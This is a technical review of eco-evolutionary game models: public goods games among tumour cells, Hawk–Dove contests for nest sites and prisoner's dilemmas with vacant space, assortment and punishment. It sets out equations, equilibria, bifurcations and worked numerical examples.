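| Neighbourhood size N | Unstable mixture | Stable mixture | Defectors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 87% | Unstable |
| 12 | 5% | 73% | Stable |
| 15 | 14% | 65% | Stable |
| 18 | 23% | 56% | Stable |
| 20 | 30% | 49% | Stable |
| 25 | None | None | Stable |

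The two mixtures meet at about 39 per cent cooperators when N is just under 21, and neither exists beyond that value of N. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and disappear.

Suppose a population starts at the stable mixture for N = 15, and N then increases slowly, perhaps because the public good diffuses further. The share of cooperators falls gradually from 65 to about 39 per cent. Once N passes 21, no stable mixture is left, and the share drops to almost zero.

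If N now returns to 15, the cooperators do not recover, because any that survive or arise by mutation make up far less than the 14 per cent they need. They can spread again only when N falls below 10.5, where a single cooperator among defectors gets back more from its own contribution than it puts in. The population then jumps to a mixture with about 78 per cent cooperators. As N increases to 15 again, their share returns to 65 per cent, which completes the loop.

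This dependence of the present state on past conditions is called hysteresis. Between N = 10.5 and N = 21, knowing the neighbourhood size is not enough to predict the mix. With linear benefits there is no such range, because the population switches at N = 10 whether N is rising or falling.

Hysteresis can occur without a stable mixture. With σ = 3 and β = 2, the response would be steepest at a cooperator share of 150 per cent, so growth keeps speeding up as cooperators become more common. Cooperators alone and defectors alone are both stable when N is between about 4.6 and 16. At N = 10, cooperators take over only if they start above 59 per cent. If a growing neighbourhood lets defectors take over, it must shrink to fewer than five cells before a few cooperators can spread again.

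Kimmel and colleagues suggest that enlarging the neighbourhood could treat cancer, for instance by making growth factors diffuse faster through a tumour. Hysteresis would make this treatment more useful, because a temporary change could have a lasting effect. In the example with N = 15, the growth rate in an empty habitat is about 6 per unit of time for the mixture and 1 for defectors alone. However, mutations that restore production in enough cells, or producers arriving from elsewhere, could undo the change.

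### Evidence from tumour cells and simulations

The evidence for S-shaped benefits comes from an experiment by Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015) with mouse pancreatic tumour cells. Cooperators produced the growth factor IGF-II, and defectors lacked the gene for it. The researchers mixed the two types in different proportions and added different amounts of serum, which supplies nutrients and growth factors from outside. They then measured how the share of cooperators changed over four days. *Eco-evolutionary public goods shared among neighbors*, an account by one of Kimmel's co-authors, explains that the original analysis described payoffs instead of cell births and deaths.

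Kimmel and colleagues fitted their growth rates to these data. With 5 per cent serum, the median estimates were β = 3.67 and σ = 1.87, and the cost was a quarter of the background growth rate. With these values and an average neighbourhood of 22 cells, the model has an unstable mixture at 23.5 per cent producers and a stable one at 78.4 per cent. At higher serum concentrations both mixtures disappear, because cells with plenty of growth factor from outside gain less from making their own.

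Nobody measured the neighbourhood size in this experiment, so Kimmel and colleagues tried every value from 4 to 40 cells. The prediction depends heavily on this size. If β and σ keep their median values, both mixtures vanish once the neighbourhood exceeds about 27 cells. Refitting β and σ for each size can partly compensate, so the data do not determine all three. The fit shows that S-shaped benefits can account for the four-day changes. To test for two stable outcomes, researchers would need to start cultures on both sides of the predicted boundary and follow them for much longer.

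Kimmel and colleagues also checked their equations against simulations in which individual cells divide and die at random. They ran 200 simulations for each setting, each starting with 90 cooperators and 10 defectors and with a carrying capacity of 1,000. With σ = 2 and β = 5, both types coexisted over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, and defectors won in large neighbourhoods. With σ = 3 and β = 2, the outcome switched sharply from cooperators winning to defectors winning.

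These results match the equations, but starting with 90 per cent cooperators provides little evidence about the lower boundary. In other simulations, which began with few cooperators, a small number of populations crossed this boundary by chance and reached long-term coexistence.

### When density sets the neighbourhood size

In a denser population, more cells may share the same public good. Kimmel and colleagues model this by dividing the population at random among a fixed number of compartments, each of which is a neighbourhood. Cells grow within their compartments for a while, then mix and spread out again. The average neighbourhood size is the total population divided by the number of compartments, so it rises and falls with density.

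This creates the same negative feedback as in the ecological public goods game, and Kimmel and colleagues conclude that it makes coexistence more likely. But the effect is small with their parameter values, because defectors survive well without the public good. For example, with linear benefits, α = 1, β = 5, κ = 0.5, a death rate of 0.1 and a carrying capacity of 1,000, defectors alone number 900 and cooperators alone 982. Each type can invade the other only if neighbourhoods contain fewer than 10 cells at the lower density and more than 10 at the higher one. If every compartment held the average number of cells, this would require between 90 and 98 compartments. In the ecological public goods game, density can vary from almost zero to most of the habitat, so group size changes much more.

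With S-shaped benefits, the compartment model gives coexistence at intermediate numbers of compartments even without strong feedback. It also shows hysteresis. When Kimmel and colleagues changed the number of compartments without restarting the population (σ = 3, β = 2), the switch between cooperators and defectors came at a different number on the way up than on the way down. The time between rounds of mixing also matters a great deal, because compartments that start with more cooperators can grow faster until the next round.

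The number of cells that share a public good may not depend on density. A nutrient that leaks from a cell, for example, might feed only a fixed number of the nearest cells, however far away they are. Coexistence is still possible if the two types have neighbourhoods of different sizes. With σ = 2 and β = 5, a few cooperators that share with only 4 others can invade a population of defectors, and defectors that draw on 29 others can invade a population of cooperators. Neither type alone is then stable, so the starting mix no longer matters as long as both are present. Kimmel and colleagues warn that a difference in neighbourhood size is hard to justify for a growth factor that spreads evenly, though it might arise in a solid tumour whose fibres guide diffusion in some directions more than others.

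## Hawks and doves competing for nest sites

In the public goods games, density matters because it changes how many players share a benefit, but it can also change the value of winning a contest. In the Hawk–Dove game, hawks risk their lives for a chance of more offspring. In a full habitat, most of those offspring die because they find nowhere to live, yet fighting is just as dangerous as in an empty one. Argasinski and Broom built a series of models on this difference, in which starting numbers can decide whether hawks take over or coexist with doves.

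### Crowding reduces the reward but not the risk

*The nest site lottery* (Argasinski and Broom, 2013) explains why crowding should act on newborns alone. The textbook logistic equation multiplies the whole growth rate, births minus deaths, by 1 − n/K. In a full habitat this factor is zero, so births and deaths both stop. If deaths exceed births and the population starts above K, both factors are negative and their product is positive, so the population grows without limit when it should decline.

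In the nest-site models, each newborn tries one of K nest sites at random and survives if the site is vacant. With n adults each holding a site, the probability of survival is s = 1 − n/K. Adults keep their sites until they die, and the population settles below K. For example, if adults produce ten newborns for every death, one newborn in ten must survive to keep the population constant, so nine tenths of the sites are occupied.

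Argasinski, Bedi and Broom (2026), in *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, apply this rule to a simple Hawk–Dove game. As in the earlier version of the game, a contest yields F newborns, all for the hawk in a mixed pair and half each otherwise. When two hawks fight, each dies with probability d/2. All animals also die from other causes at a rate Ψ, the background mortality. If q is the frequency of hawks, the growth rates per head are

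wH = sF(1 − q/2) − dq/2 − Ψ and wD = sF(1 − q)/2 − Ψ.

The vacant space s multiplies the reward F but not the risk d. Subtracting and averaging the two rates gives

dq/dt = ½ q(1 − q)(sF − dq),

dn/dt = n(sF/2 − dq²/2 − Ψ).

### Where the nullclines cross

A nullcline is a curve on which one of the variables does not change. On the frequency nullcline, hawks and doves grow at the same rate:

q = sF/d.

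On the density nullcline, births balance deaths:

s = (Ψ + dq²/2)/(F/2).

A mixed equilibrium lies where the two curves cross. Replacing s in the second equation by qd/F gives

q² − q + 2Ψ/d = 0,

so q = [1 ± √(1 − 8Ψ/d)]/2. There are two solutions if Ψ is below d/8 and none if it is above. The reward F has dropped out, so it affects how full the habitat is at these equilibria but not the share of hawks.

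If n is measured as a share of K, the determinant of the Jacobian at a mixed equilibrium is

D = (dF/4) n q(1 − q)(1 − 2q),

and the trace is always negative. The equilibrium with fewer than half hawks is therefore stable, and the one with more than half is a saddle. With F = 2, d = 0.5 and Ψ = 0.05, the model has these equilibria, apart from the unstable empty state:

| State | Share of hawks | Sites occupied | Stability |
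|---|---|---|---|
| Doves alone | 0% | 95% | Unstable, hawks can invade |
| Mixture | 27.6% | 93% | Stable |
| Boundary mixture | 72.4% | 82% | Saddle |
| Hawks alone | 100% | 70% | Stable |

In a payoff table that ignores crowding, hawks do better than doves at every mix because the reward of 2 exceeds the risk of 0.5, so only hawks remain. But if the habitat is 95 per cent full, only one newborn in twenty survives, and a contest is worth 0.1 surviving offspring. Hawks then gain ground only while they make up less than a fifth of the population. In a population of hawks, fights kill so many that 30 per cent of the sites are free. A contest is then worth 0.6, which is more than the risk, and doves cannot return. The mixed population and the all-hawk population are both stable because each maintains the level of crowding it depends on.

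A dove among hawks loses every contest and leaves no offspring, so rare doves decline at rate Ψ. A population of only hawks is therefore stable whenever it can sustain itself, which requires F > d + 2Ψ.

This result depends on doves reproducing only through contests. The full model also allows births unrelated to contests, at a rate Φ per head before crowding. Rare doves can invade a population of hawks if Φ is above ΨF/d. In the example this threshold is 0.2, a fifth of the average birth rate from contests. Above it, the saddle disappears and every population that contains both types settles at a mixture with fewer than 20 per cent hawks.

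### Reading stability from the slopes

Argasinski and colleagues show how to tell a stable equilibrium from a saddle by comparing the slopes of the two nullclines where they cross, with the share of hawks on the horizontal axis and the share of occupied sites on the vertical axis. The test applies when each variable, taken alone, returns to its own nullcline. If the nullclines slope in the same direction, the equilibrium is stable when the density nullcline is the flatter of the two. If they slope in opposite directions, it is always stable. In the example, both nullclines slope downwards. The frequency nullcline has a slope of −0.25 everywhere, while the density nullcline has a slope of −0.14 at the stable mixture and −0.36 at the saddle.

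Argasinski and Broom (2017), in *Evolutionary stability under limited population growth*, use density feedback to explain why one mixture of hawks and doves is stable and another is a saddle. If the share of hawks rises 1 percentage point above the stable mixture, more animals die in fights and occupancy falls by 0.14 points. The extra vacant space makes contests more valuable, which raises the share of hawks at which both types do equally well by 0.55 points. This is less than the 1-point rise in the actual share, so hawks lose ground and the mixture returns. At the saddle, the same disturbance lowers occupancy by 0.36 points and raises the share at which both types do equally well by 1.45 points. Hawks are still below that share, so they keep spreading.

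The 2026 paper states in its text that the equilibrium with more hawks is the stable one. This appears to be a slip, since the determinant of its own equations shows the opposite, as do the earlier papers.

The slopes are not enough if the mix, taken alone, moves away from the frequency nullcline. Argasinski and Broom give an example with two other strategies, where q is the frequency of the first:

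dq/dt = (q/3)(1 − q)(2qs − 1) and dn/dt = (4/3)n(q²s − 1/3).

Without crowding, s is 1 and the mix moves away from one half until one strategy takes over. With crowding, the population has an equilibrium in which two thirds play the first strategy and a quarter of the sites are full. A small change in this mix would grow at a rate of 0.11 if density stayed fixed, but a change in density alone shrinks at 0.15. This makes the trace of the Jacobian negative, and nearby states spiral in. Density feedback can therefore stabilise a mix that would separate two outcomes in a population of fixed size. Extinction is also stable, because the first strategy raises everyone's birth rate and a population with too few such players cannot replace its dead.

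### Sparse populations end with hawks alone

In the Hawk–Dove example, the separatrix between the mixture and hawks alone runs through the saddle. Backward integration from the saddle gives the share of hawks above which hawks take over:

| Sites occupied at the start | Share of hawks needed to take over |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 3% |
| 5% | about 14% |
| 10% | about 25% |
| 20% | about 40% |
| 50% | about 62% |
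| 82% | 72% |
| 100% | about 76% |

A population with 10 per cent hawks thus ends up with only hawks if 1 per cent of the sites are occupied at the start, but with a mixture of hawks and doves if half are. In a nearly empty habitat, a rare hawk produces newborns twice as fast as a dove, so hawks gain ground like the faster-growing strategy in a density game with a sparse population. By the time sites become scarce, hawks may be so common that their fights keep the habitat partly empty.

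A disaster can therefore change the outcome even if it kills hawks and doves in equal proportion. In the stable mixture, hawks make up 27.6 per cent of the population and 93 per cent of the sites are occupied. If a disaster leaves fewer than about 12 per cent of the sites occupied, the share of hawks stays the same, but the population crosses the separatrix and the doves die out as its numbers recover.

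Hawks gain during such a recovery because their adults are replaced faster than doves. Argasinski and Broom prove that at any equilibrium all strategies present leave the same number of newborns per death. At the mixture, a hawk has 1.72 newborns per unit of time and a death rate of 0.119, while a dove has 0.72 newborns and a death rate of 0.05. Both leave about 14.5 newborns per death, one of which finds a site. When many sites are suddenly free, more newborns survive, and the type that produces them faster increases its share of the population. *The nest site lottery* describes the same advantage for strategies with fixed birth and death rates. Among strategies with equally many newborns per death, those with the highest death rate gain most after a catastrophe, because they also have the highest birth rate.

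A common shortcut is to assume that population size adjusts at once to the current mix, which leaves only the frequency equation. In this example the shortcut gives the right equilibria and classifies them correctly, but it puts the boundary at 72.4 per cent hawks for every starting density, which is badly wrong for sparse populations. In *Background fitness, eco-evolutionary feedbacks and the Hawk-Dove game* (2013), Argasinski and Broom compare the shortcut with the full equations in simulations. Populations at high densities move quickly to the density nullcline and then follow it, as the shortcut assumes, but those at low densities stay closer to the frequency nullcline. The shortcut also produces a negative population size in a simulation of a population that dies out.

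That paper uses a slightly different version of the game, in which animals that die in a fight leave no offspring, but the equilibria have the same pattern. With 7 newborns per contest, a 50 per cent risk of death for each hawk in a fight and a background mortality of 0.01, the stable mixture has about 50 doves for each hawk. Hawks take over from a crowded mixture only if they make up more than 99 per cent of the population, so a crowded population would hardly ever reach this second stable outcome by chance.

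### A larger reward can make extinction possible

If hawks alone cannot maintain a population, those that would otherwise take over die out instead. Keeping d = 0.5 and Ψ = 0.05 and varying the reward F gives four ranges for populations that contain both types:

| Reward F | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Extinction |
| 0.14 to 0.36 | Mixture |
| 0.36 to 0.6 | Mixture or extinction |
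| Above 0.6 | Mixture or hawks alone |

Extinction becomes possible again when contests produce more offspring, because hawks then make up a larger share of a sparse population. At F = 0.3, hawks in a nearly empty habitat tend towards 60 per cent of the population. Births are then 0.15 per head and deaths 0.14, so the population recovers. At F = 0.4, hawks tend towards 80 per cent. Births rise to 0.20, but the extra fights raise deaths to 0.21, so the population shrinks. Above F = 0.6, births are high enough to support an all-hawk population.

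*Background fitness, eco-evolutionary feedbacks and the Hawk-Dove game* includes a simulation of such an extinction. With 7 newborns per contest, a risk of 0.8 and a background mortality of 0.3, a mixture with 43 per cent hawks is stable. The simulated population starts with 89 per cent hawks, just above the boundary mixture at 87 per cent, and dies out.

### Long delays near a vanished equilibrium

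As background mortality rises, the stable mixture and the saddle move towards each other. They merge at a population of half hawks when Ψ reaches d/8, and above that value neither exists. The nullclines still pass close to each other, and both rates of change are almost zero in the narrow channel between them. A population that enters the channel changes so slowly that it can look as if it has reached an equilibrium. Mathematicians call this channel a ghost attractor and the delay a long transient.

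Argasinski and colleagues simulate this with F = 1, d = 1 and Ψ = 0.126, just above the limit of 0.125. Some populations slow down for a long time and then decline rapidly to extinction, because a population of hawks cannot survive with these values.

The length of the delay follows from the equations near the point where the equilibria merged, at which half the animals are hawks and half the sites are full. Let x be the share of hawks minus one half, and ε the amount by which Ψ exceeds 0.125. Along the channel,

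dx/dt ≈ ε/6 + x²/12,

and the time needed to pass through is about 27/√ε. With ε = 0.001, this is roughly 840 units of time. An animal that faced only background mortality would live for 8 units on average, so the population can appear stable for about a hundred lifetimes. If ε is four times smaller, the delay is twice as long. At Ψ = 0.15 the same estimate is below 200, and in the simulations of Argasinski and colleagues the pause has disappeared.

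The population can still be saved during the delay if Ψ falls early enough. If Ψ falls from 0.126 to 0.12, for example, a stable mixture reappears at 40 per cent hawks and a saddle at 60 per cent. A population moving slowly through the channel then returns to the mixture if it has not yet passed the saddle, but the same fall in Ψ cannot save a population that has.

To locate the channel, Argasinski and colleagues define two further curves, which they call subnullclines. A population on a subnullcline moves parallel to one of the nullclines. On the frequency nullcline only density changes, and on the density nullcline only the mix changes, so populations do not simply follow either curve. They enter the region between the nullclines, where their paths converge into a narrow bundle close to the subnullclines. If a saddle and a stable mixture exist, the bundle runs near the curve that connects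 them. Without births from outside the game, the subnullclines cross where half the population are hawks, close to the narrowest part of the channel. The subnullclines approximate the channel's location very well when it is narrow and less well as it widens.

### Seasonal deaths

Background mortality also varies over the year in most habitats. Argasinski and colleagues add a seasonal term to the death rate of all animals:

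α(1 + sin(2πt/θ)),

where α sets the size of the swing and θ the length of a season. These deaths do not depend on strategy, yet they affect the mix. When more animals die, more sites become free, contests are worth more, and hawks gain ground until the habitat fills again.

In one simulation with F = d = 1, Ψ is 0.065, α is 0.05 and the period is 7.5 units of time. The total background mortality varies between 0.065 and 0.165. It is above 0.125, where no mixture exists, for about 44 per cent of each season, but the population does not collapse. The stable mixture becomes a stable cycle, and the saddle becomes an unstable cycle.

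The population survives because it responds slowly. The average mortality is 0.115, which is below the limit, and at that value a disturbance of the mixture takes about 40 units of time to shrink to a third of its size, so a single season is too short to change the population much. With much longer seasons, the population would probably die out during the bad part of the cycle, as the cooperators and defectors in Gokhale and Hauert's model did when the return on cooperation changed slowly.

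The subnullclines also help to predict how far seasonal changes push the population. As the death rate rises and falls, the density nullcline moves back and forth. In simulations with a few parameter values, the subnullclines for the nullcline's two extreme positions roughly enclosed the population's oscillations. Argasinski and colleagues interpret these subnullclines as thresholds beyond which the population strongly resists further change.

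### When fights take time

Contests in the nest-site game take no time. Křivan and colleagues show that long fights can also make an all-hawk population stable, even at a fixed population size. In one example from their model, 100 animals search for opponents and lose 1 unit of payoff per unit of time while they have no opponent. The population size is fixed. A hawk gains 2 against a dove, two doves gain 1 each, and two hawks lose 1 each. If every contest lasts 1 unit of time, the population settles at half hawks and half doves.

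If only fights between hawks last longer, hawks alone become stable once those fights exceed 6 units of time. At 8 units, the equations give a stable mixture with about 26 per cent hawks and a boundary at about 98 per cent, above which hawks take over. In a population of hawks, each hawk is almost always in a fight and seldom starts a new one, so it loses only about 0.16 per unit of time. A dove in that population loses about 0.22 because its contests are short and it is single for more of its life. Doves therefore cannot invade, as in the nest-site game, but here the cause is the length of the hawks' fights instead of vacant space.

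The speed of pairing matters when population size can also change. Křivan and colleagues describe a version in which single animals gain 1 per unit of time and contests reduce average growth. With fast pairing, the population settles at six animals, half of them hawks. When contest losses are deaths and pairing is not fast compared with births and deaths, doves persist, with the parameter values used, only if pairing and parting happen at more than twice the original speed.

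### When hawks can take over a site

Argasinski and Broom assume that an adult keeps its nest site for life. Křivan and colleagues instead study competition in which animals without a breeding site search for one and may challenge its owner. A hawk always takes the site from a dove. Owners reproduce faster than they die, searchers decline in number, and only fights between hawks take time.

While there are enough sites, every animal has one and both types increase. When sites run short, each hawk still has a site and doves share the rest. Hawks therefore keep increasing until they outnumber the sites, which leaves none for the doves, and the doves die out.

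Losses from fighting do not stop hawks from displacing doves. As long as there are fewer hawks than sites, no hawk has to search, so hawks do not fight each other. They start to suffer losses only after doves have lost all their sites. For instance, with ten sites and a loss of 3 for each hawk in a fight, the population settles at about 10.2 hawks and no doves. Křivan and colleagues prove that if animals find sites and opponents quickly compared with births and deaths, every starting population that includes hawks ends up with hawks and no doves.

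If searching is slower, doves can survive because hawks take longer to find their sites. In simulations with the standard Hawk–Dove payoffs, both types persisted at every speed Křivan and colleagues tried, though doves became rarer as searching became faster. With payoffs under which doves die in contests with hawks, the two types coexisted over a much smaller range of speeds. Faster encounters harm doves in this model but help them in the version without breeding sites.

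The two models of limited sites differ because crowding affects different animals. In the nest-site lottery, newborn hawks and newborn doves have the same chance of finding a place, and a full habitat protects doves by making fights hardly worth the risk. If hawks can evict adult doves, only doves suffer from the shortage, and a full habitat eliminates them. To tell which model fits a species, a biologist would need to observe how often intruders take sites from their owners and how often fights kill.

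## Prisoner's dilemmas with vacant space: assortment and punishment

Hawks and doves can coexist in pairwise contests because each type can do well when it is rare. Cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma lack this advantage, and vacant space alone does not let them persist when players meet in pairs. Two mechanisms that might are assortment, where cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, and punishment, which lowers the payoff from defecting.

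### Meeting one's own type

Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, combine assortment with vacant space. A cooperator gives its partner a benefit B at a cost C to itself, where B is larger than C. With probability m, an individual's partner is of its own type. Otherwise it tries a random place, where it finds a cooperator with probability x, a defector with probability y and nobody with probability z = 1 − x − y. The average payoffs are

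PC = m(B − C) + (1 − m)[x(B − C) − yC] and PD = (1 − m)xB.

Payoffs add to a baseline birth rate b, newborns need a vacant place, and everyone dies at rate d:

dx/dt = x[z(b + PC) − d] and dy/dt = y[z(b + PD) − d].

With n = x + y for the total density, the difference in payoffs is

PC − PD = mB − C[m + (1 − m)n].

The first term is the extra benefit that cooperators get from meeting their own type. The second is the cost of helping, which a cooperator pays only when it has a partner. Cooperators therefore gain ground if rB > C, where

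r = m/[m + (1 − m)n].

Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule. The relatedness r measures how much more likely a cooperator's partner is to cooperate than a defector's partner. In a full habitat, r equals m. With m = 0.1, r rises to 0.25 when a third of the places are occupied and to 0.53 when a tenth are occupied, because random partners become scarce while partners of one's own type do not.

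This depends on two assumptions. The first is that a cooperator without a partner does not lose C. If it did, the difference in payoffs would be mB − C at every density, and vacant space would not matter. Bacteria that release a useful substance into their surroundings lose C whether or not others are nearby, so Zhang and Hui consider their model better suited to social animals, such as male lions that form coalitions. The second is that assortment still provides partners in a nearly empty habitat, which could happen if siblings travel together or young animals stay with their parents for a while.

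Zhang and Hui cite Australian mountain possums, which are more closely related to one another where there are fewer tree dens. This only weakly supports the model, because a shortage of dens is not the same as an abundance of vacant space.

### Why a higher death rate can help cooperators

Cooperators gain ground on defectors when density is below

n* = m(B − C)/[C(1 − m)].

If mB is larger than C, n* is above 1 and cooperators gain at every density, as they would in a population of fixed size. The interesting case is mB < C. Defectors alone settle at density 1 − d/b, so a few cooperators can invade them if

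d > b(1 − n*).

A higher death rate thins out the defectors, and cooperators then lose less to them.

When the death rate d exceeds b, defectors cannot survive alone, but cooperators can. If d is below b + m(B − C), a handful of cooperators can colonise an empty habitat, because assortment gives them partners. If d is higher, they also need chance encounters with each other, so they die out below a threshold density, as in the public goods game. At still higher death rates, they die out whatever the starting conditions.

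For example, let m = 0.1, b = 1, B = 10 and C = 2.5. In a population of fixed size defectors would take over, since mB is only 1. With vacant space, n* is one third, and populations that start with both types have these stable outcomes:

| Death rate d | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Defectors alone |
| 0.67 to 1.75 | Mixture |
| 1.75 to 2 | Mixture or extinction |
| Just above 2 | Cycle or extinction |
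| Much above 2 | Extinction |

The mixture always has a density of one third. Its share of cooperators is d/2 − 1/3, which rises from zero at d = 0.67 to 17 per cent at d = 1 and 62 per cent at d = 1.9.

Zhang and Hui divide the range of parameters into as many as 15 regions. The regions differ in which types can survive alone, whether the two types have a mixed equilibrium, and whether populations approach it directly, spiral towards it or cycle around it. High death rates and high costs of cooperation favour oscillations.

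When the cost is lower, there is also a range of d in which defectors cannot invade. At C = 2, the mixture is stable from d = 0.56 to d = 2.78. Between 2.78 and 2.81, cooperators live alone at a density below n*, so defectors that arrive decline in number. Klemm and Khalil (2019) find the same order of outcomes in a spatial model in which cooperators lower their neighbours' death rates but raise their own. Whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, the population passes from defectors alone to coexistence, then to cooperators alone and finally to extinction as the baseline death rate rises.

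Zhang and Hui suggest that cooperation may therefore have come first in harsh places. With C = 2.5 and d = 1.5, for instance, cooperators can colonise an empty habitat, but defectors can invade only after cooperators have settled there. Most game models instead assume that cooperators have to invade a selfish population.

### How a growing cycle destroys its own basin

The mixture in this model can lose its stability only if C is more than 2mB. It does so when the death rate exceeds

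b(1 − n*)(C − mB)/(C − 2mB),

which is 2 in the example with C = 2.5. The eigenvalues at that point are about ±0.47i, so populations near the mixture oscillate with a period of about 13 time units. The higher-order terms of the equations show that a stable cycle appears just above d = 2. In the public goods game with the same baseline birth rate, by contrast, the cycle at this point was unstable.

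Extinction is also stable here, so only some starting conditions lead to the cycle. As in the public goods game, a population of cooperators alone has two equilibria, at densities of about 0.05 and 0.69 when d = 2. Both are saddles, and the separatrix between survival and extinction ends at the lower one.

When a few defectors enter a population of cooperators at the upper saddle, they spread until the population is sparse enough for cooperators to gain ground again. The population then recovers if it has not crossed the separatrix. As the death rate d rises, the cycle widens and the lower saddle moves to a higher density, reaching 0.08 at d = 2.1. At a critical death rate, the cycle touches both saddles, and the path from the upper saddle leads directly to the lower one. This is called a heteroclinic bifurcation.

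Above that death rate, the same path ends on the extinction side of the separatrix. The cycle no longer exists, and populations with both types die out even if they start close to the mixed equilibrium. A population of cooperators alone can still persist up to d = 2.68, so in this range a few arriving defectors are enough to drive it extinct.

### Adding punishers

A different way to protect cooperators is to let some of them punish. Nag Chowdhury, Kundu and colleagues (2021), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in the presence of policing*, study cooperators, defectors and punishers. A punisher cooperates, but it also fines each defector it meets by an amount δ and pays the same amount to do so. The row player's payoffs are:

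| | Cooperator | Punisher | Defector | Vacant place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | 0 | σC |
| Punisher | 1 | 1 | −δ | σP |
| Defector | T | T − δ | 0 | σD |

The temptation T is above 1. The last column is unusual because players also earn a payoff from vacant places, and this payoff may differ between strategies.

If x, p and y are the densities of cooperators, punishers and defectors, and z = 1 − x − p − y is the vacant space, the equations are

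dx/dt = x(x + p + σC z − d),

dp/dt = p(x + p − δy + σP z − d),

dy/dt = y[Tx + (T − δ)p + σD z − d].

The model has up to eight types of equilibrium: extinction, three with a single strategy, three with two strategies and one with all three. A mixture of cooperators and punishers generally requires σC = σP, because they differ in no other way when there are no defectors.

At extinction, the eigenvalues are σC − d, σP − d and σD − d. Extinction is therefore stable if every strategy's payoff from vacant space is below the death rate.

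The eigenvalues of a population of punishers alone are also easy to find. Take σC = 1.2, σP = 1.5, σD = 1.4, T = 1.5, δ = 0.5 and d = 1.1. The density p is constant when p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.1, which gives p = 0.8. One eigenvalue describes changes in density and equals 0.8 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.4. The other two are the growth rates of rare newcomers:

- Cooperators grow at 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.2 − 1.1 = −0.06.
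- Defectors grow at (1.5 − 0.5) × 0.8 + 1.4 × 0.2 − 1.1 = −0.02.

All three are negative, so punishers alone are stable, though defectors disappear very slowly.

A population of defectors alone is also stable. It settles at a density of 0.21, where the eigenvalues are −0.30 for density, −0.16 for cooperators and −0.03 for punishers. A saddle with 0.4 punishers and 0.1 defectors lies between the two stable states. Its eigenvalues are about −0.35, −0.10 and 0.011.

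### Which starts end with punishers

With these parameters, a punisher's payoff minus a defector's is

0.1z − 0.5(x + y).

Punishers increase relative to defectors only if vacant space is more than five times as abundant as cooperators and defectors combined. Each additional cooperator raises the amount of vacant space required as much as an additional defector does, because defectors can exploit cooperators without paying a fine.

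If there are no cooperators at the start, backward integration from the saddle gives the share of punishers above which they take over:

| Starting density | Share of punishers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 58% |
| 0.1 | about 72% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.9 | about 82% |

Sparse populations need fewer punishers because punishers earn slightly more from vacant space than defectors do. Punishers can therefore increase their share before they meet many defectors to punish.

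Nag Chowdhury and colleagues also present an example in which the outcome seems to depend even more on the start. With σC = 0.52, σP = 0.72, σD = 0.41, T = 2.6, δ = 1.39 and d = 0.5, their simulations gave these results:

| Start (cooperators, punishers, defectors) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.7, 0, 0.2 | Cooperators and defectors at a constant mix |
| 0, 0.2, 0.7 | Small oscillations of punishers and defectors |
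| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Large oscillations of all three |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0 | Growth without limit |

But most of these differences arise because one strategy is missing at the start and the equations cannot create it. The first outcome is not stable if punishers can appear, because a few punishers would increase at about 0.04 per head. In the second outcome, a few cooperators would increase at about the same rate. With these values, every start the paper reports that includes all three strategies leads to the large oscillations.

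In these oscillations, punishers outgrow cooperators while defectors are rare, because punishers gain more from vacant space. Defectors then spread by exploiting both. Once defectors are common, punishers lose so much payoff by fining them that cooperators outgrow punishers, and when the population is sparse, cooperators also outgrow defectors. Chowdhury, Kundu and colleagues (2021), in *Complex evolutionary dynamics due to punishment and free space in ecological multigames*, report similar cycles when individuals play more than one type of game.

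The cycle disappears if cooperators get enough from vacant space. In another example, σP = 1, σD = 0.7, T = 1.2, δ = 0.3 and d = 0.7. The mixed equilibrium of all three strategies becomes stable at a Hopf bifurcation when σC rises to about 0.46. At σC = 0.775 the three strategies are equally common, and above 0.844 punishers die out.

### What the payoff from vacant space does

In the equations, σC is a cooperator's birth rate in an empty habitat, although Nag Chowdhury and colleagues describe free space as an altruist that helps others and gets nothing back. If the three strategies have different σ values, some multiply faster than others for reasons unrelated to the game.

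These differences are what keeps punishers alive. If σC, σP and σD are all equal, a cooperator's payoff exceeds a punisher's by δy, so punishers lose ground to cooperators as long as there are any defectors. Defectors in turn lose ground to cooperators only if

δp > (T − 1)(x + p).

With T = 1.5 and δ = 1, punishers would have to make up more than half of all those who cooperate. A population that starts with many punishers and few defectors may thus lose its defectors before its punishers become too rare. From other starts, punishers decline first, and defectors then displace the cooperators. Once defectors are gone, cooperators and punishers earn the same, so nothing keeps their shares fixed. If the punishers' share drifts below one half by chance, defectors can return. The fine can therefore make the outcome depend on the start, but it cannot by itself maintain a stable population of punishers.

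A second problem is that vacant space does not limit the births produced by payoffs from other players. A full habitat of cooperators grows at 1 − d per head, so its density rises above 1 if d is below 1. This explains the unlimited growth in the table above. Some of the model's cycles also exceed full density, and Nag Chowdhury and colleagues discard those. A stable population of cooperators or punishers alone is possible only if d is above 1. In that case, the payoffs from other players produce too few births to replace the dead, and the payoff from vacant space has to make up the difference.

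Roy, Nag Chowdhury and colleagues (2022), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of multigames with mutations*, remove this problem by multiplying all births by the vacant space. Their model has no punishers. Players face a prisoner's dilemma in some encounters and a snowdrift game in the rest. In a snowdrift game mutual defection is the worst outcome, so it pays to cooperate with a defector. If g is the average payoff for mutual defection, the equations without mutation are

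dx/dt = x[z(x + σC z) − d] and dy/dt = y[z(Tx + gy + σD z) − d].

The effect of σC and σD is easy to test here, because density cannot exceed 1 whether they are zero or not. If both are zero, extinction is always stable, and defectors can always invade a population of cooperators. A population of only cooperators has a constant density when zx = d, so rare defectors grow at zTx − d = d(T − 1), which is positive. Cooperators and defectors can coexist only if g is negative, which happens when more than half of the encounters are snowdrift games.

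In one of the paper's examples, d = 0.15, T = 1.06 and g = 0.323, and 69 per cent of encounters are prisoner's dilemmas. Without payoffs from vacant space, defectors outgrow cooperators at every density. A population of only defectors never has more than 0.08 births per head, so every population that contains defectors dies out.

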